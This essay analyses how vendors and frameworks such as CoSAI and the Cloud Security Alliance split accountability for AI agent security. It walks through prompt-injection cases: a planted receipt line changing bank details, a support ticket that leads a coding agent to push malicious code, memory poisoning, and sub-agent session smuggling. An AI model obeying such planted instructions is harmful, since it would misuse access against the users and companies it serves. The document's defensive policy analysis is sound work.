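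Customers who build their own agents take on more responsibility. Jesse Liberty's *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development*, a blogger's summary of Microsoft's documentation, says that the Microsoft Agent Framework supplies basic tools, while application developers have to validate inputs, configure the agent's tools and secure the flow of data. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, Microsoft holds customers responsible for meeting the laws and safety standards that apply to their agents, including those they create with Microsoft's own catalogue and sample code.

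### Anthropic's four layers

In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the instructions and guardrails that the model works under, a narrower meaning than most engineers give the word. The environment is the product the agent runs in and the files, websites and systems it can access there.

In Anthropic's example, an employee asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model reads the photos of the receipts and plans the steps. The harness might include an instruction to flag anything over $100. The tools include the expense software, without which Claude could read the receipts but not file them. If the software rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the environment determines whether Claude can look up the expense policy on the company's shared drive.

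Anthropic trains Claude to recognise prompt injections, monitors traffic to block attacks and has outside testers try to break its systems. In Anthropic's own apps, users choose which tools to enable and whether Claude may take each action freely, only with approval or not at all. Anthropic says its safeguards "are not a guarantee" and encourages customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. Microsoft says more forcefully that customers are accountable for prompt injection, but both companies leave customers much the same work.

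Anthropic rightly concludes that security depends on defences at every level and on the choices of everyone involved, but this doesn't help much after an incident. Suppose a planted line on a receipt gets an expense agent to change an employee's bank details. The model missed the injection, the harness had no rule about bank details, the expense tool allowed the change and the employee had left approvals off. An investigator could use Anthropic's layers to find all four weaknesses, but not to decide which party should have caught the attack or who should pay to fix the damage.

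OpenAI's guide for security chiefs is more definite about the harness, which it leaves to whichever party hosts the agent.

Anthropic also answered NIST's request. In *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, Pik (2026), who writes for the security vendor Backslash Security, interprets that answer as a shared responsibility model and warns that NIST's standards can later become regulation. Anthropic says in its submission that "AI agent" has no settled definition, which it considers healthy in some ways because people are still trying out many designs. But the lack of a definition makes it harder for a customer to decide which of its products a vendor's duties for "agents" cover.

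### The argument from customer control

The usual case for making the customer answer for an agent's actions goes like this:

1. The customer chooses the agent's tools, data and permissions.
2. Whoever chooses these controls what the agent can do.
3. Whoever controls an activity should answer for it.
4. So the customer should answer for the agent's actions.

Non-Human & AI Identity Journal's *Why do AI agents complicate shared-responsibility models?* argues that a provider can secure its platform but "cannot own the business decision" to let an agent read mail or trigger a payment. AWS, for example, doesn't know whether a particular shop wants its support agent to issue refunds, and the shop wouldn't want AWS to decide for it.

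The customer chooses most of an agent's tools and permissions, but only from what the vendor offers. Microsoft says that a provider may expose controls as settings, which implies that it may not. Vendors also set the defaults, and many customers never change them. A default can be cautious, like Claude Code's approval requests, but if a vendor shipped the same agent with approvals off, a customer who left the settings alone would have chosen very little. It would still be fair to expect a large company to check the settings before connecting an agent to its payment system, though less fair to expect this of a five-person firm.

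Even a customer that examines every setting controls only which actions the agent can take, not which of them it takes. An agent with permission to refund up to $100 can still refund the wrong person, because the model chooses the recipient. The argument's weakest point is that it doesn't explain why controlling the range of possible actions amounts to controlling the actions themselves.

The vendor has a good deal of control over what happens inside that range. Anthropic, for example, puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of guessing. If the training works badly, an agent may guess where it should have asked, and the customer can't inspect the model to find out why or retrain it. (A customer that brings its own model may be able to do both, which is a good reason for Microsoft to leave model safety to that customer.)

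The model can also change after the customer has set everything up. AWS acknowledges that updates can alter a model's behaviour and tells organisations to retest their agents after each one. This is sensible if the customer knows an update is coming and can keep the old version while testing. Otherwise the agent may behave differently even though its permissions haven't changed.

A vendor could answer that the customer also chose the model and shouldn't have given it any power whose misuse the customer couldn't tolerate. This is convincing for a refund agent with a low cap, but less so for agents that companies buy because they can handle tasks nobody planned for. Customers also have little evidence for comparing models. Anthropic says that no rigorous standard test exists for how well agents resist prompt injection, and that companies test their own systems by their own methods without independent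 checks. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Google asked for benchmarks made for agents in its own filing to NIST. Until such tests exist, a customer responsible for prompt injection has to rely on the vendor's own account of how often these attacks succeed against the model.

The principle that whoever controls an activity should answer for it is hard to reject, but it gives a share of the responsibility to everyone who has some control. It also assumes that they can use that control. For example, AWS says that employees who have to approve every action start approving by reflex, which means "shifting liability to humans who have been placed in a position to fail". A customer can end up in the same position if it has to manage dozens of settings around a model it can't examine.

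If a shop's agent refunds the wrong person, the shop owes the right person an explanation and probably the money, and it shouldn't send them to the model vendor instead. The shop is also at fault if it gave the agent access to refunds without a cap. But the vendor should answer to the shop if the mistake came from an unsafe default or an update that the vendor didn't announce.

### The missing business context

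Vendors also argue that they can't recognise a harmful action. Suppose an agent deletes 40,000 customer records. The company may have ordered the deletion to comply with a privacy law, or the agent may have misread a request to remove duplicates. The command, login and permission are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows what the company wanted can tell them apart.

Some vendors can't see an agent's commands. AWS says that neither it nor the model providers have access to customers' prompts and responses on Bedrock. Many customers choose Bedrock for this reason, so they can't reasonably blame AWS for not reading their data and catching a mistake.

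The Technology Policy Institute reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both said in filings to NIST that current federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If an agent deletes records it had permission to delete, for example, nobody has broken in.

The reply is a good reason not to make vendors decide which deletions a company wants, but it isn't a reason to excuse them from making deletions safer in general. AWS lists operations that should go to a human for a final decision, including changes to valuable production data, financial transactions and sending sensitive information outside the company. It wrote this list without knowing anything about a particular customer's business. A harness maker could likewise require confirmation before any bulk deletion, or keep the deleted records for 30 days, without knowing why the company wants them gone.

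Such defaults have a drawback, since customers who are asked for approval too often may start approving everything. To reduce the number of requests, Anthropic now offers a mode in which Claude Code shows its whole plan for approval before it starts. This is easier for the user, but the plan may list only "remove duplicates", and the agent can still make a mistake later when it decides which records are duplicates. A period in which the company can restore deleted records seems better here because it works even if nobody was paying attention. It doesn't help with a leak, though, because the company can't recall data that has already left.

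The table shows how each vendor divides the work. AWS and Anthropic say more about who should do what than about who is accountable, so their columns mostly describe tasks.

| Part | Microsoft | AWS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Microsoft for Copilot, both parties on Azure's AI services, the customer if it brings its own | AWS secures the place where the model runs; the customer tests its behaviour | Anthropic trains and tests it, but gives no guarantee |
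| Harness | Microsoft for Copilot, the developer for a custom agent | The customer builds and secures it, with AgentCore's controls if it wants them | Anthropic supplies it in its own products; users set the approvals |
| Identity | The customer manages identities and access | AgentCore can issue the identity; the customer limits its rights | The customer chooses the permissions |
| Actions | The customer, who is accountable for how it applies AI | AWS names nobody, but wants a human to decide on high-consequence operations | Anthropic names no single party and points to everyone's choices |

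## One accountable party per component: the CoSAI framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) says there should be "exactly one accountable party per component" of an AI system to prevent overlaps. Its governing board approved the AI Shared Responsibility Framework, which contains this rule, on 26 May 2026. The vendors' schemes mostly list tasks. The Frontier Model Forum asks model developers, deployers and users to make deliberate choices about an agent's design and authority "as appropriate", but does not specify who is accountable when nobody makes one of those choices.

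CoSAI is an industry project under OASIS, a standards organisation. People from Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Dell and Cisco reviewed the framework, but CoSAI says the framework doesn't necessarily represent its members' views. A customer can't hold any of these companies to it unless a contract includes the same terms.

### Layers, roles and operating models

CoSAI starts from the three-layer models that Microsoft and others published and expands them to five layers:

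- *Business and usage* covers the company's policies, the risks it accepts and the regulations it has to meet.
- *Information* covers the data that the system uses, including what an agent may retrieve and remember, and employees' use of AI tools that nobody approved.
- *Application* covers the software built around the model, including an agent's tools and guardrails.
- *Platform* covers the services that host and run models and agents.
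- *Model provider* covers the model itself, its training data and its documentation.

Requirements start in the business layer and pass down to the others. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), the post that launched the framework, gives the example of a hospital with an AI diagnostic tool. The hospital has to show US regulators who checked the tool's outputs before it went into use and what happened when the underlying model changed. It can do this only if the companies in the lower layers supply the evidence.

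The framework has eight roles: model provider, platform provider, application developer, harness maker (CoSAI's "agentic provider"), data provider, model operator, user and governance staff. Data providers supply data for training or for the system to read in use, model operators run models for others to call, and governance staff set rules and assign accountability. One company can have several roles. However, most of CoSAI's tables have only five columns. Users and governance staff share a column, and data providers and model operators have none, so a company that supplies data can't look up its responsibilities in them.

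CoSAI distinguishes four operating models. Three of them, AI-SaaS (such as Microsoft Copilot), AI-PaaS (such as Amazon Bedrock) and IaaS, correspond to the three cloud models.

The fourth model, Agent-PaaS, is for platforms on which customers build agents, such as CrewAI Enterprise. The provider supplies the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, a catalogue of tools and the means for a human to intervene. The customer defines the agent's workflow and limits, chooses and configures its tools, and decides when a human must intervene. A separate category makes sense because these customers buy a harness but not a finished agent, while a vendor of ordinary hosted models supplies neither.

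### Who answers for the application and its prompts

For the application layer, CoSAI assigns four components:

| Component | Model provider | Platform provider and harness maker | Application developer | User or deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and implementation | Not involved | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Plugins and data connections | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
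| Safety systems | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Integration security | Not involved | Support | Accountable | Responsible |

Each row has exactly one accountable party, as the rule requires. The last column is harder to understand because, if "responsible" means doing the work, the deploying organisation builds the safety systems and the developer is accountable for them. That is backwards for an agent built by an outside firm, and CoSAI elsewhere lists implementing these controls among the developer's duties.

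CoSAI also assigns each kind of prompt to whoever answers for the state of the text that reaches the model:

| Kind of prompt | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user types | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for planning, calling tools and coordinating steps | Customer | Harness maker | Application developer |
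| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

In the SaaS column, the application developer is the vendor of the finished product. Splitting prompts by kind is a good idea, because an attacker who controls a retrieved document calls for a different defence from one who types into a chat window. Unfortunately, retrieved documents are a common route for prompt injection, and on a PaaS they are the only kind of prompt with no single owner.

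### The chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI tests the framework on a company's customer-facing chatbot. A prompt injection gets past its guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. Four parties each answer for something:

- The model provider answers for how easily the base model falls for prompt injections, and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for keeping its customers' systems apart, so that the damage stays within one of them.
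- The application developer answers for the guardrails, the checks on inputs and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and having a plan for incidents.

CoSAI says this changes the question from whose fault the leak was to which layer's controls failed and who has to fix them. CoSAI's framework is more useful than Anthropic's four layers, which don't identify who should have dealt with each weakness.

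But the developer's duty overlaps with the organisation's. Suppose the chatbot belongs to an online shop and needs some personal data to tell customers where their parcels are going. The shop tells an outside developer to connect the chatbot to the order database, and the developer connects it to the whole database. The shop is responsible for its decision about which data the chatbot could access, and the developer is responsible for the access controls that should have limited each customer to their own orders. Each can say the other should have specified the limit, which is the kind of argument CoSAI wanted to prevent.

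The answer also depends on which part of the framework the shop consults. If the attacker typed the instructions into the chat window, the prompt table makes the shop accountable for the state of that input, while the chatbot case makes the developer accountable for checking it. These may be different duties, but CoSAI doesn't define the boundary between them.

### The support ticket under the same rules

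In the support-ticket incident, a coding agent read a planted instruction in a ticket and used a programmer's token to push a change to GitHub. CoSAI doesn't discuss the case, but the roles in its framework fit most of the parties.

| Party | CoSAI's role | What it answers for or has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model provider | The model's weakness to planted instructions, and documenting it |
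| Harness maker | Agentic provider | Safety controls around tool calls |
| Whoever connected the agent to the tickets and GitHub | Application developer | The connections, their security and the safety systems |
| Operator of the ticket server | Possibly a data provider | Data quality and provenance |
| GitHub | None that clearly fits | Nothing specific |
| Deploying organisation | Governance | Access rights, usage policy and incident plans |
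| Programmer who set the task | User | Following the policy and reporting anything odd |

The most important question is who counts as the application developer. If the company bought a finished coding agent, the vendor is responsible for the application's design and plugins under AI-SaaS, and the company is responsible for how it configures them. If the company assembled the agent itself, it is responsible for the design, plugins and configuration. Many companies will buy a finished agent and then connect their own ticket server to it, and CoSAI doesn't settle whether that is configuration or development.

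In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, the security consultant Chuvala (2026) treats every MCP server that a company connects to Claude as the company's own component, which it must list, test and answer for. This works for a server that the company runs, but it goes too far for one that GitHub runs, because the company can't change that server's code and can only decide whether to connect it.

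The planted text is also hard to place in the prompt table. The programmer didn't type it, so it most resembles a retrieved document. For a finished product, that classification would make the vendor accountable for the state of a ticket in its customer's support queue. The vendor can train the model to distrust such text and make the harness ask for confirmation, but it can't control what strangers write to its customer.

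CoSAI's division still helps assign repairs. The company could ask the harness maker to require confirmation when an agent that has read outside text tries to push code. Whoever set up the connections could stop the same agent from both reading tickets and changing code. The company's identity team could issue a token limited to one code repository. The rule protecting the main branch on GitHub has no obvious owner, because none of CoSAI's tables include controls inside the system that an agent changes.

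### Who answers for the outcome

CoSAI's framework assigns accountability for each component, but not for the result of the components working together. Suppose everyone in the ticket case had done a reasonable job. The model provider had reduced the success rate of prompt injections and published the remaining rate. The harness offered approvals, and its documentation covered the risk of turning them off. The filter on incoming tickets caught every known attack, and the company had reviewed and approved the agent's access. A new kind of planted instruction could still get through, and the company would ship a malicious package to its customers. The model provider would be accountable for the model's weakness, but nobody in CoSAI's tables would be accountable for the shipped package.

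The launch post has the same problem. CoSAI describes a financial firm whose agent negotiates contracts with suppliers. The harness maker is responsible for the engine that coordinates the agent's reasoning, and the application developer for the guardrails on what it may agree to. The firm is accountable for the business rules and for deciding when a human must be involved. CoSAI says the firm should settle, before deploying the agent, who owns the failure if it accepts terms that nobody authorised. That is good advice, but the framework is meant to help with this decision, and CoSAI doesn't make it even for its own example.

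An agent can cause harm even when no component fails. SiliconANGLE gives the example of an agent with legitimate access to Salesforce and email that sends confidential customer records to the wrong person, with every action within its permissions. SiliconANGLE proposes tracing the decision instead of the technology, from what the business wanted, through the authority it gave the agent and the action itself, to the consequences and the recovery. Every handover would have a named owner. It says companies have become better at assigning permissions and technical duties, but often nobody owns the business outcome.

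A company can fix this within the framework. At the end of the same section, CoSAI restates its rule as one accountable party per *activity*. CoSAI's tables have no row for running a support agent, but that is an activity, so the company could add a row and enter the head of support. She couldn't repair the model or the harness, but she could take the agent offline and would have to explain the leak.

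In CoSAI's defence, the framework is mainly for assigning repairs and gathering evidence, and it leaves legal consequences to contracts and regulation. A single person who answers for everything may also become a scapegoat for failures elsewhere. But a company needs both that person and an accountable party for each component, because a customer whose data has leaked shouldn't have to find out which layer failed before anyone will talk to them.

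### How accountability moves with autonomy

CoSAI holds different parties accountable for an agent's behaviour depending on how autonomous the agent is. One example is an agent that helps a company pay its invoices.

At L0 and L1, a clerk starts every step, such as looking up an invoice or filling in a form. The user or the organisation is accountable for what the agent does, and the application developer has to give the clerk enough information to make good decisions.

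At L2 the clerk approves a plan, and at L3 the clerk watches while the agent pays invoices within set limits. The application developer is now accountable for the agent's behaviour and must make the approvals or the limits work. The harness maker must supply reliable monitoring and enforcement that the developer can configure.

At L4 the clerk handles only exceptions, and at L5 reviews the payments afterwards. The developer and the harness maker now share accountability for what the agent does. The organisation still answers for the agent's limits and for the rules on when people step in. At L5, CoSAI also advises the organisation to have the harness maker accept contractual accountability for decisions that cross into other areas of the business.

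The case for this shift is that a clerk who no longer sees individual payments can't prevent a bad one, while the companies that built the limits can. They can also fix a flaw for all their customers at once, and they have more reason to do so if they are held responsible for the damage. Even after months of testing a harness, a customer may know less about it than the people who wrote it.

The argument is weaker at L2, where a human still approves each plan. If the agent displays the plan correctly and the clerk approves a payment to the wrong supplier, it's hard to see why the developer should answer for it. But if the display hid the supplier's bank details, the developer should clearly answer for it.

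Other schemes leave accountability with the customer however autonomous the agent is. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) makes an organisation that builds autonomous agents on a model responsible for their design, data flows and operational security. The model provider is responsible for the infrastructure, the model's integrity and the platform's safeguards. The NHI Management Group makes the enterprise accountable for permissions, monitoring and content handling once an agent chooses its actions at runtime. The Cloud Security Alliance goes furthest and gives each agent an owner who can't delegate accountability.

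The best reason for these schemes is that the company decides how much autonomy to grant. Under CoSAI's rule, a company that uses an outside developer's agent is accountable for the agent's behaviour when a clerk starts each step, but the developer becomes accountable once the clerk only approves the agent's plans. The company could reduce its accountability by supervising less. It also assigns the agent's autonomy level, so it could shift accountability to the developer on paper by changing the level in its own inventory. CoSAI limits this by keeping the company accountable for the agent's boundaries at L4 and L5, but it should probably do the same at L2 and L3.

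Suppliers may also reject the accountability that CoSAI gives them. AgenFleet's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the terms of a platform for running agents, disclaims responsibility for security incidents caused by outside tools, including MCP servers. AgenFleet's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source engine, and the terms assign responsibility for the engine's behaviour and security to its maintainers and, "by extension", to whoever deploys and configures it. If a company used such an agent at L4, CoSAI would have the harness maker share accountability for the agent's behaviour. It isn't clear whether the harness maker would be AgenFleet, which disclaims responsibility for the engine, or OpenClaw's maintainers, who may have no contract with the company.

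Chuvala supports the framework but leaves out most of the shift when he applies it to Claude. He says that Anthropic's tools for building agents help developers but don't make Anthropic accountable for the application. He also tells companies to set limits on autonomy themselves, because their contracts with Anthropic don't. His is the one detailed attempt to apply the framework to a major provider's agents, and it makes the customer accountable for the agent at every level.

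The move from L1 to L2 matters most when a company buys its agents, because in a company that builds its own, it only passes accountability from one department to another. It seems best to treat the company's accountability to outsiders separately from its suppliers' accountability to it. At every level, the company should answer to the people its agent harms, since it chose to use the agent and they had no say. The developer and the harness maker should answer to the company for more as its staff see less of the agent's work. CoSAI's levels would be a good basis for dividing accountability between the company and its suppliers, but they don't make the company accountable to outsiders at every level.

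### Contradictions in the text

CoSAI breaks its own rule of one accountable party per component by making two parties share accountability at L4 and L5, where there is the least human supervision to make up for confusion. In its list of required evidence, it also names two accountable parties for three of the five layers, such as the developer and the harness maker for the application layer.

One could keep the rule by dividing an agent's behaviour into smaller parts, each with one accountable party. Chuvala does this for a company that runs its application on Cloudflare and calls Anthropic's model from there. Cloudflare is accountable for keeping the application available, and Anthropic for keeping the model available. This works for availability because an engineer can usually tell which service went down. It is much harder to work out how much of a bad payment is due to the harness that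 planned it and how much to the guardrail that let it through. Smaller parts also mean more parties, which makes it less likely that anyone is accountable for the whole payment.

CoSAI also gives conflicting answers on who is responsible for tool safety. Its description of the roles gives the harness maker the primary duty for safety controls around tool calls and the developer a supporting one. Its table for the application layer makes the developer accountable for plugins and safety systems, with the harness maker only supporting. If a support agent calls a refund tool with the wrong amount, the developer could cite the description to argue that the harness should have stopped the call, and the harness maker could cite the table to blame the developer. The table assigns the work itself to the deploying organisation, so the conflict can't be resolved by saying that the harness maker does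 the work and the developer answers for it.

Another CoSAI table shows how the customer and the provider split responsibility for each layer under the four operating models. It labels all 20 provider cells "provider-managed", which means that the provider owns and operates the layer. But it labels seven of the matching customer cells "customer-owned", which means that the customer is fully accountable and the provider offers no default controls. The two labels contradict each other. The more detailed tables in the appendix are clearer, so a company should use those instead. For an application on IaaS, for example, the provider manages access to the infrastructure and the customer owns the application.

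The operating models also conflict with the autonomy levels. If a company runs an L5 agent on rented machines, it owns the application layer under the IaaS rules and is fully accountable for it, but under the autonomy rules the developer and the harness maker share accountability for the agent's behaviour. CoSAI doesn't say which rule takes precedence. It also labels both its layers and its autonomy levels with an L, so "L3" can mean either the application layer or a supervised agent.

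The tables don't mention the agent's own identity. In the row for identity and access management, the organisation is accountable and the platform provider does the work. That row belongs to a layer that CoSAI describes as being about how end users consume AI, so it covers employees' logins but doesn't settle who should issue a separate login to an agent or withdraw it when the agent is retired. CoSAI asks the harness maker to build a permission system for agents and wants an agent's identity in its logs, but neither measure gives the agent an identity. In the ticket case, GitHub received only the programmer's token, and the framework doesn't specify who should have replaced it.

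CoSAI has addressed the subject separately in *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026), which came out three weeks before the framework. A future version of the framework could use that work to add a row with an accountable party.

### Responses since May 2026

Version 1.0 still seems to be the current one. In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) lists the framework among its publications. Companies can explore the layers with an online tool, CoSAI Wizards' *Layer Integration Matrix*, which appears to come from Bill Stout, one of the framework's three main authors. The tool is based on draft 0.7, so its assignments may differ from those in the approved text. It assigns one primary party per "concern", a third unit in addition to CoSAI's components and activities.

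Chuvala's mapping, published in June, seems to be the only detailed public response. He sells consulting on the framework, so he has a reason to find it useful, but he also invites corrections, and the mapping needs some. For example, he classifies Claude on Amazon Bedrock as IaaS, while CoSAI lists Bedrock as AI-PaaS. Under IaaS, the customer would have to run and secure the model-serving software that Amazon runs on Bedrock. Other companies will probably misclassify Bedrock too, since a consultant who works with these systems every day did.

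Chuvala's most practical advice concerns the information layer, for which he holds the customer accountable in every operating model. A vendor's promise not to train on a company's data does not fully meet that responsibility, though many companies think it does. Chuvala notes that Anthropic may still keep data from its API, typically for 30 days, and that an agent's memory can carry information from one session to the next. He says that most companies have no rules on what an agent may remember, who can read it or when to delete it. He also sees applications send whole customer records to a model that needs only one field. CoSAI is less consistent about who is accountable for data. When employees use outside AI services such as ChatGPT, its table lists the service provider as accountable for data governance, even though the employees choose what to paste in.

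Chuvala also notes that version 1.0 doesn't cover accountability between agents that work together. CoSAI requires harness makers to supply controls on communication between agents and application developers to configure them. But if a company's purchasing agent sends a payment request to another supplier's payment agent, which then sends the money, CoSAI doesn't say who is accountable for the payment. Chuvala says another CoSAI group is working on the problem and advises companies to map these cases by hand until that group finishes.

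## The agent owner: accountability that cannot be delegated

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), every agent has an owner, which answers for everything the agent does and can't pass that duty on. This rule would apply to the payment agent. The alliance added it in June 2026 because it had designed its main AI security document, the AI Controls Matrix, for AI services in general.

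### The AI Controls Matrix

The matrix is a spreadsheet of 247 security goals, or control objectives, in 18 domains such as auditing, application security and business continuity. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), the alliance's own announcement, the matrix includes everything in the alliance's older one for cloud services, so companies that already use the older one don't have to start again. A separate domain of 13 controls covers the model, including how to keep attackers from corrupting it.

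The matrix divides the work among five roles. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the alliance defines model providers as those that develop, train and distribute models, and cloud service providers as those that supply the underlying infrastructure. The orchestrated service provider, which works between the model and the application, comes closest to the harness maker. The application provider supplies the finished application, and the AI customer uses it.

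Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* reports that some controls in the first version of the spreadsheet belonged to one role and others to several. This is looser than CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component. The table traces three controls using the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026).

| Control | Goal | What providers do | What the AI customer does |
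|---|---|---|---|
| AIS-11, agent security boundaries | Limit each agent according to its role, the sensitivity of the data and the environment | Set, document and test the limits | The same |
| AIS-13, sandboxing | Run tools and plugins in isolation from critical systems | Build the isolation and test it for escapes | Check the provider's isolation before adopting the product |
| AIS-15, prompt differentiation | Help the model tell the user's instructions from data and system instructions | Mark each piece of text with its source | Check that the provider's method works |

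For sandboxing and prompt differentiation, the customer mostly checks someone else's work. It can request audits or documentation, and the matrix comes with 320 questions for assessing vendors. A large bank can probably get good answers, but a small firm may have to accept whatever the vendor publishes.

AIS-15 deals most directly with prompt injection. The guidelines give the same general instructions to all four kinds of provider, even though a cloud provider that only rents out machines doesn't control how the application formats its prompts. Marking the text doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the marks.

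AIS-11 matters more in the support-ticket case, because a boundary between reading tickets and changing code could have stopped the attack. The guidelines give all five parties the same eight steps for this control, including documenting who owns each control. The company therefore has to determine for itself who should set the boundary, and document it.

### Where agents outgrow the matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance says agents raise questions of responsibility that the matrix does not cover, because they work autonomously, keep memories between sessions, use tools across organisations and delegate parts of their tasks to other agents, called sub-agents.

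Suppose an attacker plants a false bank account number in an agent's memory in March, and the agent pays money into that account in May. Nothing went wrong with the model or the payment system in May, and it is hard to say which of the five roles should have checked the memory in between.

To find gaps like this, the alliance maps the owners of the controls onto a more detailed plan of an agent. The plan comes from a companion paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), and has ten layers in three groups:

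- infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3)
- agency, environment and execution (layers 4 to 7)
- governance and accountability (layers 8 to 10)

In the ticket case, the model that followed the planted text would presumably belong in the first group and the push to GitHub in the second. The question of who is responsible for the malicious package that reached customers, which CoSAI's tables left open, belongs in the third.

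The alliance holds the agent owner responsible, defining it as the entity with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". The owner can still hire other companies to build, run and monitor the agent. The head of support was accountable in the same way for the refund cap, and the alliance extends that accountability to everything the agent does.

### Owner, user and sponsor

Companies already use the word "owner" for several other roles. Suppose a company with 300 remote employees has an agent that buys their laptops.

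The company is the *agent owner* because it deployed the agent. The agent records its orders in the finance system, whose manager is the *system owner*. She is accountable for the system's security and who can log in, but not for what the agent buys. The office manager who asks for 300 laptops is the agent's *user* and is accountable for the request and for following company policy.

The idea of a *human sponsor* comes from Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Microsoft found that companies were adding agents faster than they could list them, and that some agents had no clearly accountable sponsor. In response, Microsoft argues that "no environment should ever have an agent without a human to answer for it." It wants every agent to have its own identity, with a record of who created it, what it is for and who sponsors it. The head of purchasing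 could sponsor the laptop agent.

SiliconANGLE also says each agent should have an owner, but it means a named person the company can call at 2 a.m., not a team or a shared inbox. That is much closer to Microsoft's sponsor than to the alliance's owner, which is an "entity" and can therefore be a company. A company needs both kinds of owner. For example, the head of purchasing can switch off the agent tonight, but if she leaves next year, the company is still accountable for it. The company also has to replace her, because otherwise nobody may notice that the agent has kept its access after its task has ended.

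### A leak three agents away

The laptop agent places its order with a supplier's sales agent and sends it a file with the home addresses and phone numbers of all 300 employees. The sales agent forwards the file to a courier's agent with a request to book the deliveries. The courier's agent posts the file on a tracking page that anyone can open.

The matrix's five roles fit this case poorly because they describe the supply chain of one AI service. This case involves three services, each of which may have its own model, harness and customer. The alliance's June model adds accountability chains for sub-agents, which connect an agent's owner to the work the agent delegates.

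The courier's responsibility is the easiest to determine. It owns the agent that published the file, so it is responsible for the publication. It can't pass that responsibility to the company that made its model, although it may have a claim against that company.

The supplier owns the sales agent and is accountable for what the agent did with the file. The courier needed the addresses and perhaps the phone numbers, but the supplier should have known what the courier's agent would do with them. If the supplier had told its agent to use any courier with a free van, it would also have to explain that instruction.

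The buyer is responsible for sending the file. Its agent could have asked for a price first and sent the addresses only after someone had approved the supplier. The buyer is also accountable to its employees, who gave it their addresses and may never have heard of the courier.

The definition of an agent owner doesn't by itself settle whether the buyer is also responsible for the publication. If "all agent actions" covers only the buyer's own agent, the buyer's responsibility extends no further than sending the file. The phrase could also include the supplier's and courier's agents, since they were working on the buyer's task, which would make the buyer responsible for the whole leak.

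If the laptop agent had started a sub-agent inside the buyer's own systems, both readings would give the same result because the buyer would own both agents. When the agents belong to different companies, the broad reading seems better, at least towards the employees, who shouldn't have to trace the leak themselves. The courier would still be accountable for its own agent, since the buyer's accountability doesn't cancel anyone else's.

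The broad reading is hard on the buyer, which may not have known that a third agent was involved. Kolhe (2026) warns in *Control the Chain, Secure the System* that each handoff between agents multiplies access. He describes an attack called Agent Session Smuggling, in which a sub-agent inserts a stock trade that the user doesn't notice. A buyer could reduce its exposure by having its agent send less data and requiring suppliers to disclose any other agents they use.

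### Dividing responsibility afterwards

Some writers would divide accountability instead of giving it to one owner. SiliconANGLE argues that agents spread authority across models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers, and that the industry needs a shared model of accountability for the results. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate each party's share.

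They start with how much a party contributed to the harm:

*contribution = probability of the harm as events happened − probability of the harm without that party's decisions*

Each party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution to the harm, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen that harm. The standard is what a well-informed company in its position should have expected, so failing to look for risks doesn't excuse a company. Any remaining share goes to institutions, such as standards bodies or certifiers, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

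In the laptop case, suppose any one of the three companies could have prevented the leak by handling the file properly. Removing any one company's mistake then lowers the probability of the leak to zero, so all three contributed equally. If all three could have foreseen the leak and institutions bear no responsibility, each company bears a third.

Many people would find that too generous to the courier, which published the file, and too harsh on the buyer. If the buyer couldn't reasonably have foreseen the leak, its share would fall to zero. The formula doesn't determine whether the other two would then split the responsibility equally or share it with institutions.

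Hu and colleagues call the contribution "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity". Investigators would have to estimate it from records of each agent's actions, tool calls and permissions. In the laptop case, three companies would have to keep such records and share them after a dispute has begun.

The method could help the companies divide the cost among themselves. It is much less useful to an employee who wants the address taken down this afternoon and needs one company to handle the request. The two approaches are compatible if the buyer answers to its employees first and the three companies divide the cost later.

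### Accountability without control

The deploying organisation should be the agent's owner and answer to the people the agent harms. Someone must always answer to them, and only the deploying organisation knows the whole purpose of the agent's work, so only it can explain whether a particular action should have happened.

Unlike the vendors' argument from customer control, this argument doesn't need to assume that controlling an agent's permissions means controlling what the model chooses. But it gets weaker when several companies' agents work together. The laptop buyer knew why it wanted the laptops but didn't know about the courier, and the courier didn't know what the buyer had promised its employees about their data. None of the companies knew the whole purpose. A better reason to hold the buyer accountable is that it collected the addresses and started the chain.

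The main objection is that an owner, such as a sponsor inside a company, may be blamed for things they can't control. Mondaq points out that the people who built an agent, requested it, administer it and are listed beside it in the inventory may all be different. One of them needs the practical authority to inspect, restrict, suspend and retire the agent. If only the IT department can suspend the laptop agent and nobody there answers the phone at weekends, the head of purchasing will be blamed for something she had no way to stop.

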